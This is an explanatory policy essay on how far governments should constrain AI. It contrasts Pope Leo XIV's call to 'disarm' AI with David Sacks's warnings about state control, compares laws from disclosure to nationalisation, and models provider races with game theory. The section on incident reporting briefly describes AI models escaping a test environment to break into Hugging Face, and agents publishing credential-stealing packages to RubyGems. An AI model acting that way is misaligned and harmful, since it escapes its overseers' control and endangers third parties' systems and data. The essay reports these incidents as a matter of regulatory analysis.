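# Government intervention to constrain AI, and the danger of state control

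## The call to disarm AI and the objection to state power

In 2026 governments, AI companies and their critics argued over whether the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) should restrain it through voluntary promises or the state should do so through law. On 25 May Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a papal letter on faith or society) that called for the "disarming" of AI and for more active political involvement in its development. Later that week David Sacks, a technology investor who advises the White House, answered that governments could use sweeping power over AI to censor, watch and control their citizens. Both men fear a concentration of power, in which a few people can impose decisions that others can no longer check or reverse, but Leo sees it forming in private companies while Sacks expects it from officials.

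### What Leo XIV means by disarming

In paragraph 110 of the encyclical, Leo XIV defines disarming AI as freeing it from the mentality of "armed" competition. He says this "does not mean rejecting technology". He describes the competition as "economic and cognitive" as well as military, with companies and countries racing to build more powerful algorithms and gather larger datasets for "geopolitical or commercial dominance". He also demands that people stop assuming that technical power "automatically confers the right to govern", and that AI be taken out of monopolistic control and opened to debate.

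The definition concerns the people who control AI and their relations with everyone else, and it sets no limit on how capable a system may be. A very powerful model could meet it if its makers were not racing and had to answer to others, and a weak model could fail it if a single company controlled it. The definition is hard to turn into a rule because an inspector can measure the computing power behind a model far more easily than its owner's motives.

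Near the end of the paragraph Leo writes that "merely regulating it is insufficient". On his account law is necessary, but the purposes that AI serves must also change. In paragraph 106 he asks for "robust legal frameworks", oversight by independent bodies, informed users, and politicians who do not leave the matter to others. In paragraph 107 he wants politics to be "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". Letters from Leo's *The Data Center Revolt Finds Its Champion in Pope Leo XIV* reports that he repeated the demands of paragraph 106 to a group of Catholic legislators in August and told them that their task was "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely".

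Leo XIV starts his case for politics from the factual premise, in paragraph 5, that states once did most of the steering of innovation, but private and often transnational companies now drive it, with more resources than many governments have. He also argues that even successful "alignment", the engineers' term for making AI systems act in keeping with human values, would leave open whose values the systems follow. A more moral AI, he writes, "is not enough if that morality is determined by a few". Unless people outside the companies can debate those values, he expects the companies' moral vision to become the "invisible infrastructure" of systems that everybody uses.

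At the presentation of the encyclical, Pope Leo XIV defended the word "disarm", saying that he had deliberately chosen a strong word to attract attention (Holy See Press Office, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). He compared AI with nuclear technology and said that every great technical power needs "adequate moral discernment and public control". He leaves the form of public control over AI largely to others. Paragraphs 106 and 107 of the encyclical name no agency, no penalty and no point at which an authority may stop a company.

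### Sacks's reply

Sacks was President Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, and by May he co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He answered the pope on X. According to the blog Techflie (2026), which reproduces the post, he began by agreeing that AI should help people and should not lead to "domination or exclusion". MRC Free Speech America, an advocacy group that took his side, quotes his objection, which asked how people who "hand governments sweeping power over AI development in the name of safety" can prevent its use to "censor, surveil, and control citizens". He cited Orwell's *1984* and called this "the real alignment problem". Engineers apply the term to an AI's values, but in his view the values of whoever controls the AI most need aligning.

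He has also described how he thinks the abuse would happen. In remarks that appear in Rude Vulture's *Venture Capitalists Are Unhappy With The Pope’s Anti AI Crusade*, he predicted that AI oversight bodies would become tools of censorship, as he thinks the "trust and safety" systems at social media companies did. In his view, an office set up to guard against one danger comes to treat opinions as dangerous too. In November, days after Democrats had won the midterm elections, he made the prediction more specific on a podcast. According to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a partisan account, he expects a federal department of AI that must approve every frontier model and that withholds approval until the developer has dealt with "disinformation and misinformation".

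Sacks has an interest in the outcome. Christopher Hale, a Democratic politician who writes a newsletter on the pope, remarked in Letters from Leo's *The Grand Humbling* that the objection conveniently favours lighter regulation of firms in which Sacks invests. Sacks was also involved in a policy dispute. On 21 May, Trump had postponed an executive order on AI, and MRC Free Speech America cites a Politico report that Sacks was a leading voice against signing it. These are reasons to check his claims carefully, but they do not answer his question.

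The question does target more than Leo requested. Legal frameworks and independent oversight need not amount to "sweeping power over AI development", and in paragraph 108 Leo XIV wants communities to share in the oversight, in line with subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level able to take them. In *Pope Leo XIV Takes on Silicon Valley*, DiResta, Hale and Patja (2026) ask whether the encyclical opposes centralised power rather than technology. On that reading, Leo and Sacks start from the same premise. Sacks still has a point, because a political system able to slow down companies richer than many governments would have to be strong, and Leo does not explain what would keep the "independent" oversight he requests independent.

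### Who decides what a model does

Leo and Sacks both assume that controlling AI brings power over people. The reason is less obvious to someone who has only used AI by asking a chatbot questions.

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers, its parameters. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the parameters against vast amounts of text and other data until the model performs well. Developers run this process but do not choose the parameters by hand, which is what Leo XIV has in mind when he writes that current AI systems are more "cultivated" than "built", and that even their designers have a limited understanding of how they work. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models in existence at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026.

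Training such a model takes large data centres and a lot of electricity, so few companies can do it. A company that develops AI models and offers them for use is called a provider. The main American providers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX; Chinese providers include DeepSeek. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September. This suggests how few people need to agree for the whole field to change course, or at least to appear to change course.

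Most people who use a frontier model send their requests to a data centre that runs it, and never hold the model's parameters. The provider can therefore retrain the model to refuse certain requests, give it standing instructions that users do not see, screen what goes in and out, close accounts, or switch the model off. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship and so blocked everyone, after what it said was about 90 minutes' warning, and that access returned about three weeks later. A government that can command a provider can have a model withdrawn from all its customers within hours.

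Open-weight models differ because their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the models. No provider can recall the copies or impose new instructions on them, so control passes to whoever owns the computers.

### Three things "disarm" can mean

The nuclear comparison makes "disarm" sound somewhat stronger than Leo's definition of it, and people who argue about disarming AI can easily mean different things by the word.

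Paragraph 110 uses "disarm" in the sense of ending a race. Competitors would stop trying to outdo one another, but they would not have to give up anything they had already built. Providers could in principle agree among themselves to do this. But states are also competing, because Leo counts the pursuit of geopolitical dominance as part of the race. According to MRC Free Speech America, Trump said he postponed the order of 21 May because too much regulation could hurt American efforts to stay ahead of China. A government with that aim has a reason to keep the race going, and disarming AI in Leo's sense would mean restraining the government as well as the companies.

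Disarming AI in the military sense means keeping it out of certain military decisions. The New Republic's *Pope Leo XIV Takes on the Silicon Valley Oligarchy* notes that the pope did not mean his call in this sense, though he treats the subject elsewhere in the encyclical. In paragraphs 198 to 200, Leo XIV writes that nobody may entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems. He adds that humans must keep effective control over the use of lethal force, and that investigators must be able to reconstruct how a system used in war reached its decisions. Sacks's objection hardly applies to these duties, because they fall mainly on armed forces and so take power away from the state.

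The most demanding sense of disarming AI is removing a capability from everyone, which is also the sense closest to nuclear abolition. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans the weapons outright for the states that join it. In paragraph 194, Leo XIV welcomes the treaty and warns that it may remain largely symbolic because the major nuclear powers have stayed out. The counterpart for AI would be a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Leo does not demand this in paragraph 110. Matthew Walther, a Catholic editor whose essay Hale describes in Letters from Leo, goes further than Leo. He calls AI "unambiguously evil" and wants people to resist it outright. Enforcing a universal ban would require somebody to know what every large data centre is doing and be able to stop it, so Sacks's question about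 surveillance is most serious for this form of disarmament.

### Two questions and four positions

The exchange of May 2026 conflates two questions. One is whether it is enough to rely on provider consent, a restraint on AI that holds only because the provider agrees to it and that the provider may withdraw. The other is what citizens risk from state intervention, meaning any use of state authority that binds a provider whether or not it agrees.

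Suppose that a provider has trained a model able to break into a bank's computers, and promises not to release it until the model is safe. Whether the provider keeps that promise once a rival releases something similar depends on competition, money and the people in charge. Now suppose that a government office has the legal power to forbid the release. The office might some day use that power to demand that the model stop criticising ministers, and whether it does depends on the law, the courts and the next election. A person can consistently trust the provider, the office, both or neither.

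Sacks holds that voluntary restraint by AI companies can be enough and that state power is the danger. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to "pace the frontier", Sacks answered "go ahead". In The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, he argues that OpenAI and Anthropic are the frontier, so they can choose to slow it, and that if they insist on regulation first, the public will suspect them of trying to shut out competitors. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, summarizes this as advice that the companies do not need Washington's permission. Sacks also expects self-interest to help, because customers avoid unpredictable models and because a provider whose product enables a serious cyberattack faces huge product-liability claims. But courts enforce product-liability law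 whether or not companies agree to it, so some of the restraint that Sacks counts as voluntary rests on state authority.

Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November, clearly represents the opposite position, that consent fails and the state can be trusted with the remedy. His plan, as Freedom Bunker quotes it, would create an agency with power to "inspect labs, block releases, and order a pause or command a shutdown". He wants the agency to be independent, so his trust in government has limits. Senator Bernie Sanders would go further in one respect by giving the public a 50 per cent stake in the major AI companies. According to ANI (2026), in *David Sacks Warns Govt AI Control Risks 'CCP-Style' System*, he argues that systems built on collective human knowledge should benefit society broadly. This argument is more about who should profit than about danger.

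Nobody in the exchange clearly argues that consent is enough and that state power is nothing to fear. Trump comes closest. He reportedly postponed the May order because he thought it would hurt American progress, with no mention of tyranny, and weeks later his own Commerce Department cut off access to Anthropic's models. But that directive bound a provider without its agreement, so he does not consistently rely on consent.

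The remaining view is that consent fails and state power is also dangerous. Leo XIV probably holds this view, although he does not put it in these terms. He asks for law because private power escapes public oversight, but he also condemns the race for geopolitical dominance. In paragraph 132, he denies that truthful information comes from "centralized or automated control". In a passage that Contending Modernities quotes, he values democracy as a way to stop "small elite groups" from monopolising power, and officials can form such a group as easily as executives can.

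Doubt about consent is also common among people who agree on little else. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he proposes to slow. According to Wagman (2026), Amodei himself has described AI companies as "the next tier of risk" and has said that leaders like him should not decide the technology's future. In November, he followed his September essay with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for legislation.

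Anyone who distrusts both the companies and the state needs intervention that stops short of state control, meaning a government's power to direct how an AI system is built or used. Requiring a company to publish safety tests gives officials much less of that power than owning half the company would. The bipartisan Senate bill under negotiation before the November elections falls somewhere between the two. Freedom Bunker reports that negotiators wanted to let the government block the release of models deemed unsafe and let the companies challenge each decision in federal court.

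## Degrees of government intervention, from disclosure to ownership

People who argue about "government intervention" in AI often have different measures in mind. These measures range from a duty to disclose risks, through audits, stop orders and licences, to state ownership.

Four questions help show how much power a measure moves from a provider to officials: who decides what happens to a model, what standard they apply, who can review the decision, and whether officials gain the use of the model for their own purposes. The last question bears most directly on Sacks's objection, because a government that wants to censor or watch people with AI needs a working model or control over someone who has one.

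| Degree | Who decides | By what standard | Who can review the decision | Does the state gain use of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | The provider | Its own safety framework | The public, informally | No |
| Liability | The provider, then a court if harm follows | The legal duty of care | Higher courts | No |
| Mandatory audit | The provider, under an auditor's eye | The provider's framework or a public standard | The regulator | No |
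| Orders to correct or halt | An official, when danger appears | A finding of danger | Courts, often after the order takes effect | No, but officials can limit who else has it |
| Licensing | An official, for every covered model | Conditions for approval | Courts | For testing |
| Public charter | A legislature or authority, for the whole company | Public terms | Courts, or voters where a legislature decides | For testing |
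| State shareholding | A board on which the state votes | The owners' interests | Other shareholders, through courts | Through influence |
| Ownership | Officials | Government policy | The legislature, and courts in some cases | Yes |

The table ranks measures by how much power they give officials, not by how tightly they constrain AI. A government that owns shares in a provider could press it to release models faster, while a strict audit rule could keep a model off the market without giving officials any say over its design. Actual laws combine several degrees of intervention.

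Suppose that, in the earlier example, the provider's own testers discover a month before the planned release that its new model can break into a bank's computers. What happens next depends on the law.

### Disclosure and incident reporting

California's SB 53, which is in force, leaves decisions about AI models to their providers but requires disclosure. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025 after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, as Goodwin recounts in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a cutoff known as a compute threshold. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four duties for covered providers: publish a safety framework, post a report on each new model before releasing it, send their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency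 Services, and report critical safety incidents.

The provider in the example would therefore assess the danger under its own framework, complete the paperwork, and then decide whether to release the model. The state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty for breaches of the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), but no official can forbid the release. The California Legislature conceded in *California SB 53* (2025) that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

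The provider would probably not have to report the discovery as an incident. LawAI, a legal think tank, points out in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that three of SB 53's four categories of incident cover only physical harm that has already happened. If a provider loses control of a model, or a foreign state steals the model's parameters, the provider need not tell California unless somebody dies or is injured. A report must include only a date, a reason, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. SB 53 gives the emergency office no power to demand a technical investigation afterwards.

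New York has enacted the RAISE Act, which works in much the same way. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the RAISE Act with SB 53 and parts of the European Union's AI Act as laws that generally require providers to assess and disclose how they manage risk.

The EU's duties for general-purpose models are in force too. Providers of models that the EU considers a "systemic risk" must test them, including by attacking them, and report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, a body within the European Commission. Lawmakers wrote the definition of a serious incident for finished AI products, before they added rules for the underlying models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI doubts that it covers a cyberattack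 that causes no physical damage. The Commission's guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines do not bind companies or courts.

LawAI thinks that legal uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI reported one incident in 2026 but not another. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI told the AI Office. It did not report an incident in May, in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Under a disclosure law, much of what the regulator learns depends on how the provider interprets "serious".

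### Liability and audit

Under liability, a court usually gets involved only after harm has occurred. In the example, thieves use the released model against the bank, the bank sues, and the court decides whether the provider took enough care. A provider that expects to lose such a case may decide on its own to hold the model back. Two bills would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026): Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act. Liability gives officials hardly any additional power. But it deters poorly when the possible damage exceeds everything the provider owns, because a court can't collect more than that.

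A mandatory audit requires a company to let an outsider examine it before anyone has sued. Illinois requires one under SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the annual independent audit as a significant step beyond California's and New York's laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the rest of the act closely follows those laws' definitions and thresholds. Providers must report critical incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. Only the state's Attorney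 General can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

How much an audit achieves depends on the standard the auditor applies. SB 315 requires providers to implement their safety frameworks as well as publish them, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). An auditor could record a breach if a provider released a model that can rob banks despite a framework that ruled this out, but might find nothing wrong if the framework set no such limit.

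The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require both kinds of check. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, wrote it, and Obernolte introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925. A provider with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire an auditor to check whether it follows its own framework. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, the provider would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident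 of certain kinds.

That test replaces the provider's standard with a public one, and the bill gives much of the job of interpreting it to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would license the verifiers, set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and could order extra assessments at any time. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models proved too dangerous, unless the verifier had identified the fault and recommended an adequate fix. The bill requires verifiers to prove their independence from the AI industry but not from the Commerce Department, and a firm that needs the department's licence to stay in business will probably pay attention to what officials there want.

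In the example, once the verifier concluded that the model's new ability had made an earlier favourable assessment outdated, it would have seven days to report this. The provider would then have a week to say what it planned to do, and the verifier another week to assess the plan. The bill does not itself require the provider to follow the verifier's recommendations, but it lets the Under Secretary write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

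### Orders to stop a model

The same bill would require a verifier that saw an imminent catastrophic risk to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then overrule the provider and suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based only on a preliminary determination. The provider would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger were too imminent. A provisional order would lapse within 45 days. During that time the provider could demand a hearing inside the department, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, but it could challenge the order in court only on constitutional grounds. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times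 with new findings. The provider could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which could set the order aside only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

The standard for an order is somewhat looser than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable chance of harm. On a literal reading, a present risk of a distant disaster could qualify. A Secretary could then act on the bank-hacking ability before anyone had tried to misuse it. That may be the intent, but the wording also gives a hostile Secretary a good deal of discretion.

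An order could also apply to some people and not others. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives allows restrictions by "categories of persons" and by purpose, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Under that wording, the Secretary could close the bank-hacking model to private customers without restricting an intelligence agency's access. The emergency section does not let officials demand a model they do not already have, so the state would gain no new use of it, but it could become one of the few users left.

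The bill would protect against improvised orders. No federal official, including the President, could cite imminent catastrophic risk to restrict a frontier model except through this procedure, and a provider could sue to block any attempt to bypass it. The protection applies only when that risk is the stated reason, so it would not stop an official who relied on a different danger and a different law. Congress would also receive a copy of every order within three days.

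### Licences and charters

Under an emergency-order system, the provider may release its model unless officials act. Licensing forbids training or releasing a model until an authority approves it, so the provider cannot proceed if officials do nothing. The provider in the example would submit its test results and wait. An agency that distrusted the model could refuse approval, and one that disliked the provider could keep asking for more tests. Courts can review a refusal, but delay is harder to challenge. Sacks's prediction of a federal department that withholds approval over "misinformation" depends on this approval requirement, which disclosure and audit laws do not have.

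A registration rule can resemble licensing but work differently. The FRONTIER Act would forbid large providers to develop or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers ownership and contact details, and the bill does not authorize the Under Secretary to reject it because of what a model can do.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would go well beyond registration. She released an outline on 1 October, but there is no bill text yet. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress would decide whether a company valued at $1 billion or more may do business, while smaller companies would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority. Every charter would need reapproval after ten years.

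A charter sets conditions on the company as well as its models. Under Jayapal's outline, boards would include a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a technical safety specialist. Executives would certify the company's safety every quarter under penalty of perjury. A company could own AI systems or AI infrastructure, but not both. The outline does not define an "AI company", so nobody can yet tell how many businesses the conditions would cover.

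High-risk systems would also have to pass tests in isolated government facilities and win federal approval before release. The government would hold the bank-hacking model in one of these facilities for testing, but the outline gives officials no general right to use it. Even after approval, federal inspectors could directly order its shutdown. The provider would also depend on the government for its next charter. It could challenge a refusal by the authority in court, but no court can order Congress to pass a charter, so politicians would decide for the biggest providers. Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, defends the idea by comparing AI companies with banks, pharmaceutical firms and nuclear plants, which already have to accept conditions set in the public interest before they can open.

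### Shares and ownership

A state that holds shares exercises power from inside the company. Bernie Sanders, for example, has proposed a 50 per cent public stake in the major AI companies. If the public's shares carried votes, its representatives could hear about the bank-hacking ability when the executives did and help decide what to do. A regulator needs statutory authority to block a release, but a shareholder may vote for almost any lawful reason, including a wish to sell the model to the army. Other investors could sue if the board harmed the company, but citizens who disliked its choice would usually have no claim.

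The design of a government's stake in an AI company matters more than its size. Non-voting shares held by a fund that only collects dividends would transfer a lot of money but almost no control. They would still give the government a financial reason to approve the company's model releases.

Nationalisation removes the provider as a separate decision-maker. Officials would decide whether to release the bank-hacking model, lock it away or use it against a foreign bank, and they might keep it because of the ability that alarmed the testers. Any review would come from the legislature, or from the courts if somebody had grounds to sue, and would depend on how much the government kept secret.

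### Congress in December 2026

No federal statute yet imposes any of the American measures described here, apart from existing liability under general law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 Democratic seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each house. Democrats will therefore need some Republican senators for almost any AI law, and many more Republicans if President Trump vetoes it.

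Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, as AP reports in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and in September he signed a voluntary accord with technology executives. But the White House also sent Congress a legislative framework in March, which, according to AP, asks lawmakers to protect children, keep electricity costs down, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship, and educate Americans in using AI. None of these measures would much affect the provider in the example. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might do well to align their bills with the framework, but that it could be difficult to satisfy their own voters at the same time.

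The main dispute is over pre-emption, or letting federal law displace state law. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws it considered onerous. That effort had stalled in the courts by June, when Obernolte and Trahan published a draft that would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Republican Representative Erin Houchin backed the draft because she thinks "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would put America behind China. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, objected to restricting states, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

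The FRONTIER Act came out of that draft. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, with no end date. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of law the bill targets. State attorneys general could still sue providers under the federal rules. Preemption would spare providers from answering to several rule-makers at once, and would leave one federal department to write the rules, license the verifiers and issue the emergency orders.

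Trahan is now reworking the bill. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, the new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, so states could still pass stricter laws. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. In September he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so unless the House and Senate act within weeks, Trahan will have to reintroduce hers, with or without him. It will compete with proposals that go much further, including the ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Representative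 Greg Casar introduced in September.

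## Why providers' consent might not be enough

People who doubt that AI companies can restrain themselves usually have one of two complaints. Some expect the companies to break their promises when it matters. Others think a few executives should not decide such things for everyone, however well they behave. A provider that kept every promise for twenty years would answer only the first complaint.

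### The argument from effectiveness

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded part of the first complaint at the Vatican presentation of Leo XIV's encyclical. He said that every frontier laboratory, including his own, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing" (Olah, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*). He listed the need to make money and to stay at the research frontier, geopolitical pressure, and "pride and ambition". He believes that many people in the industry are sincere, but that the incentives will influence them anyway.

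Olah asked for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing". He mentioned governments among the groups that should push events in a better direction, but he proposed no law. A critic can embarrass a company and cannot stop a release. The argument from effectiveness therefore goes further than he did:

1. When an AI model does serious harm, many of the victims are people who neither built it nor bought it.
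2. Holding a model back costs the provider that does so.
3. Rivals that carry on gain some of what the cautious provider gives up.
4. A provider that is free to withdraw a promise is most likely to do so when keeping it costs most.
5. One capable provider that refuses to hold back can undo much of what the others achieve.

If this is true, restraint that depends only on providers' consent will probably fail in the cases that matter most. In the earlier example of a model that can break into a bank's computers, depositors who never used the model lose their savings if it is released. But a provider that delays release pays for months of extra work while a rival signs up its customers. The pressure to release is therefore greatest just when the provider's promise first protects anyone. If the rival then releases a similar model, thieves can use that one, and the first provider's delay will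 have achieved little.

The claim about holdouts is the least general of the five. It holds for hacking, where a criminal needs only one provider. It is much weaker for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because each provider that fixes the fault protects its own users whatever the others do. A holdout may also be in another country and not bound by any pact among American companies.

### A worked example

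The dispute over consent is largely about what a provider gains by abandoning a shared commitment. In this example, two providers each choose whether to hold back a risky model or race to release it. The numbers are invented and represent the benefit to each company, with the provider's payoff first in each pair and its rival's second.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
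| **Provider races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds back, the provider gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the provider gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back does not help, because it does not change the payoffs.

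A penalty for racing helps if it is large enough. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. If it exceeds 2, a lone racer ends up with less than 3, and a provider that races against another racer ends up below 0, so holding back is better whatever the rival does. A fine of 10 therefore works only if the chance of paying it exceeds 20 per cent. An expected penalty between 1 and 2 deters a provider whose rival is racing but not one whose rival is holding back, so restraint by both would not last.

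Suppose instead that there is no penalty, but a lone racer gets only 2, perhaps because customers distrust a rushed product. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one half. Consent can then work without the state if each company thinks the other more likely than not to keep its word, but two companies that distrust each other will still race.

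The temptation to race also changes over time. A provider that races alone might gain 2 in a quiet year and 5 after a breakthrough. Keeping its pledge through several quiet years is therefore little evidence of what it will do after the breakthrough.

Larger groups need more trust. If each of five providers independently keeps its word with probability 0.9, all five do so with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. For a 90 per cent chance that all five keep their word, each must be about 98 per cent reliable. Real providers are not independent, since they face the same investors and much the same news. If they tend to keep or break their promises together, the chance that all five keep them is higher than 0.59, though never above 0.9. In the friendlier version of the example, where a lone racer gets only 2, suppose that one provider racing is enough to spoil the others' restraint. A provider should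 then hold back only if it thinks there is more than a 50 per cent chance that all four others will. If the four act independently, each must be about 84 per cent reliable.

### What the race models add

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, analyse the same kind of game in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), using letters in place of numbers. They conclude that a company has more reason to cooperate if it trusts the others more (*p* in the example), if mutual restraint brings more (the payoff of 3), if holding back alone hurts it less (0), if racing alone gains it less (5), or if a general race is worse for everyone (1). They use "cooperation" to mean maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, so cooperating companies may still compete on everything else.

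Askell and colleagues are more hopeful about consent than the one-off example suggests, because companies interact repeatedly. A provider that races while its rival holds back gains 2 in that round, getting 5 instead of 3. If the rival then races in every later round, the provider loses 2 each time, getting 1 instead of 3. Holding back is therefore better for a provider if it expects more than one further round and the companies can see what each other is doing. But if AI progresses very fast, they add, the race may resemble a single round, because the winner might not need to care about retaliation.

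*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that single round. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

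Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also makes the AI more dangerous if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n* with *n* teams, so the cost is ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

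*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

If μ, which sets how much skill counts in the race, is 1 and enmity is at its maximum, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If enmity falls by half, two teams take every precaution and the risk falls to zero, but five teams still face a 60 per cent chance of disaster. A higher μ also makes the race safer, because a team gains less by cutting corners when skill counts for more.

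In the model, teams skimp on safety even though every team would lose everything in a disaster, because each compares the danger it adds with the chance that a rival wins. This counters a common defence of consent, that executives would not risk a catastrophe that would hit them too.

Its results on information are less settled. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, this knowledge raises the risk from 50 to about 67 per cent. They also found that extra teams reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win a large field. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a later analysis, finds that rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart,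 but cut more corners if they learn that they are close. A law that makes providers publish their models' capabilities could therefore have either effect.

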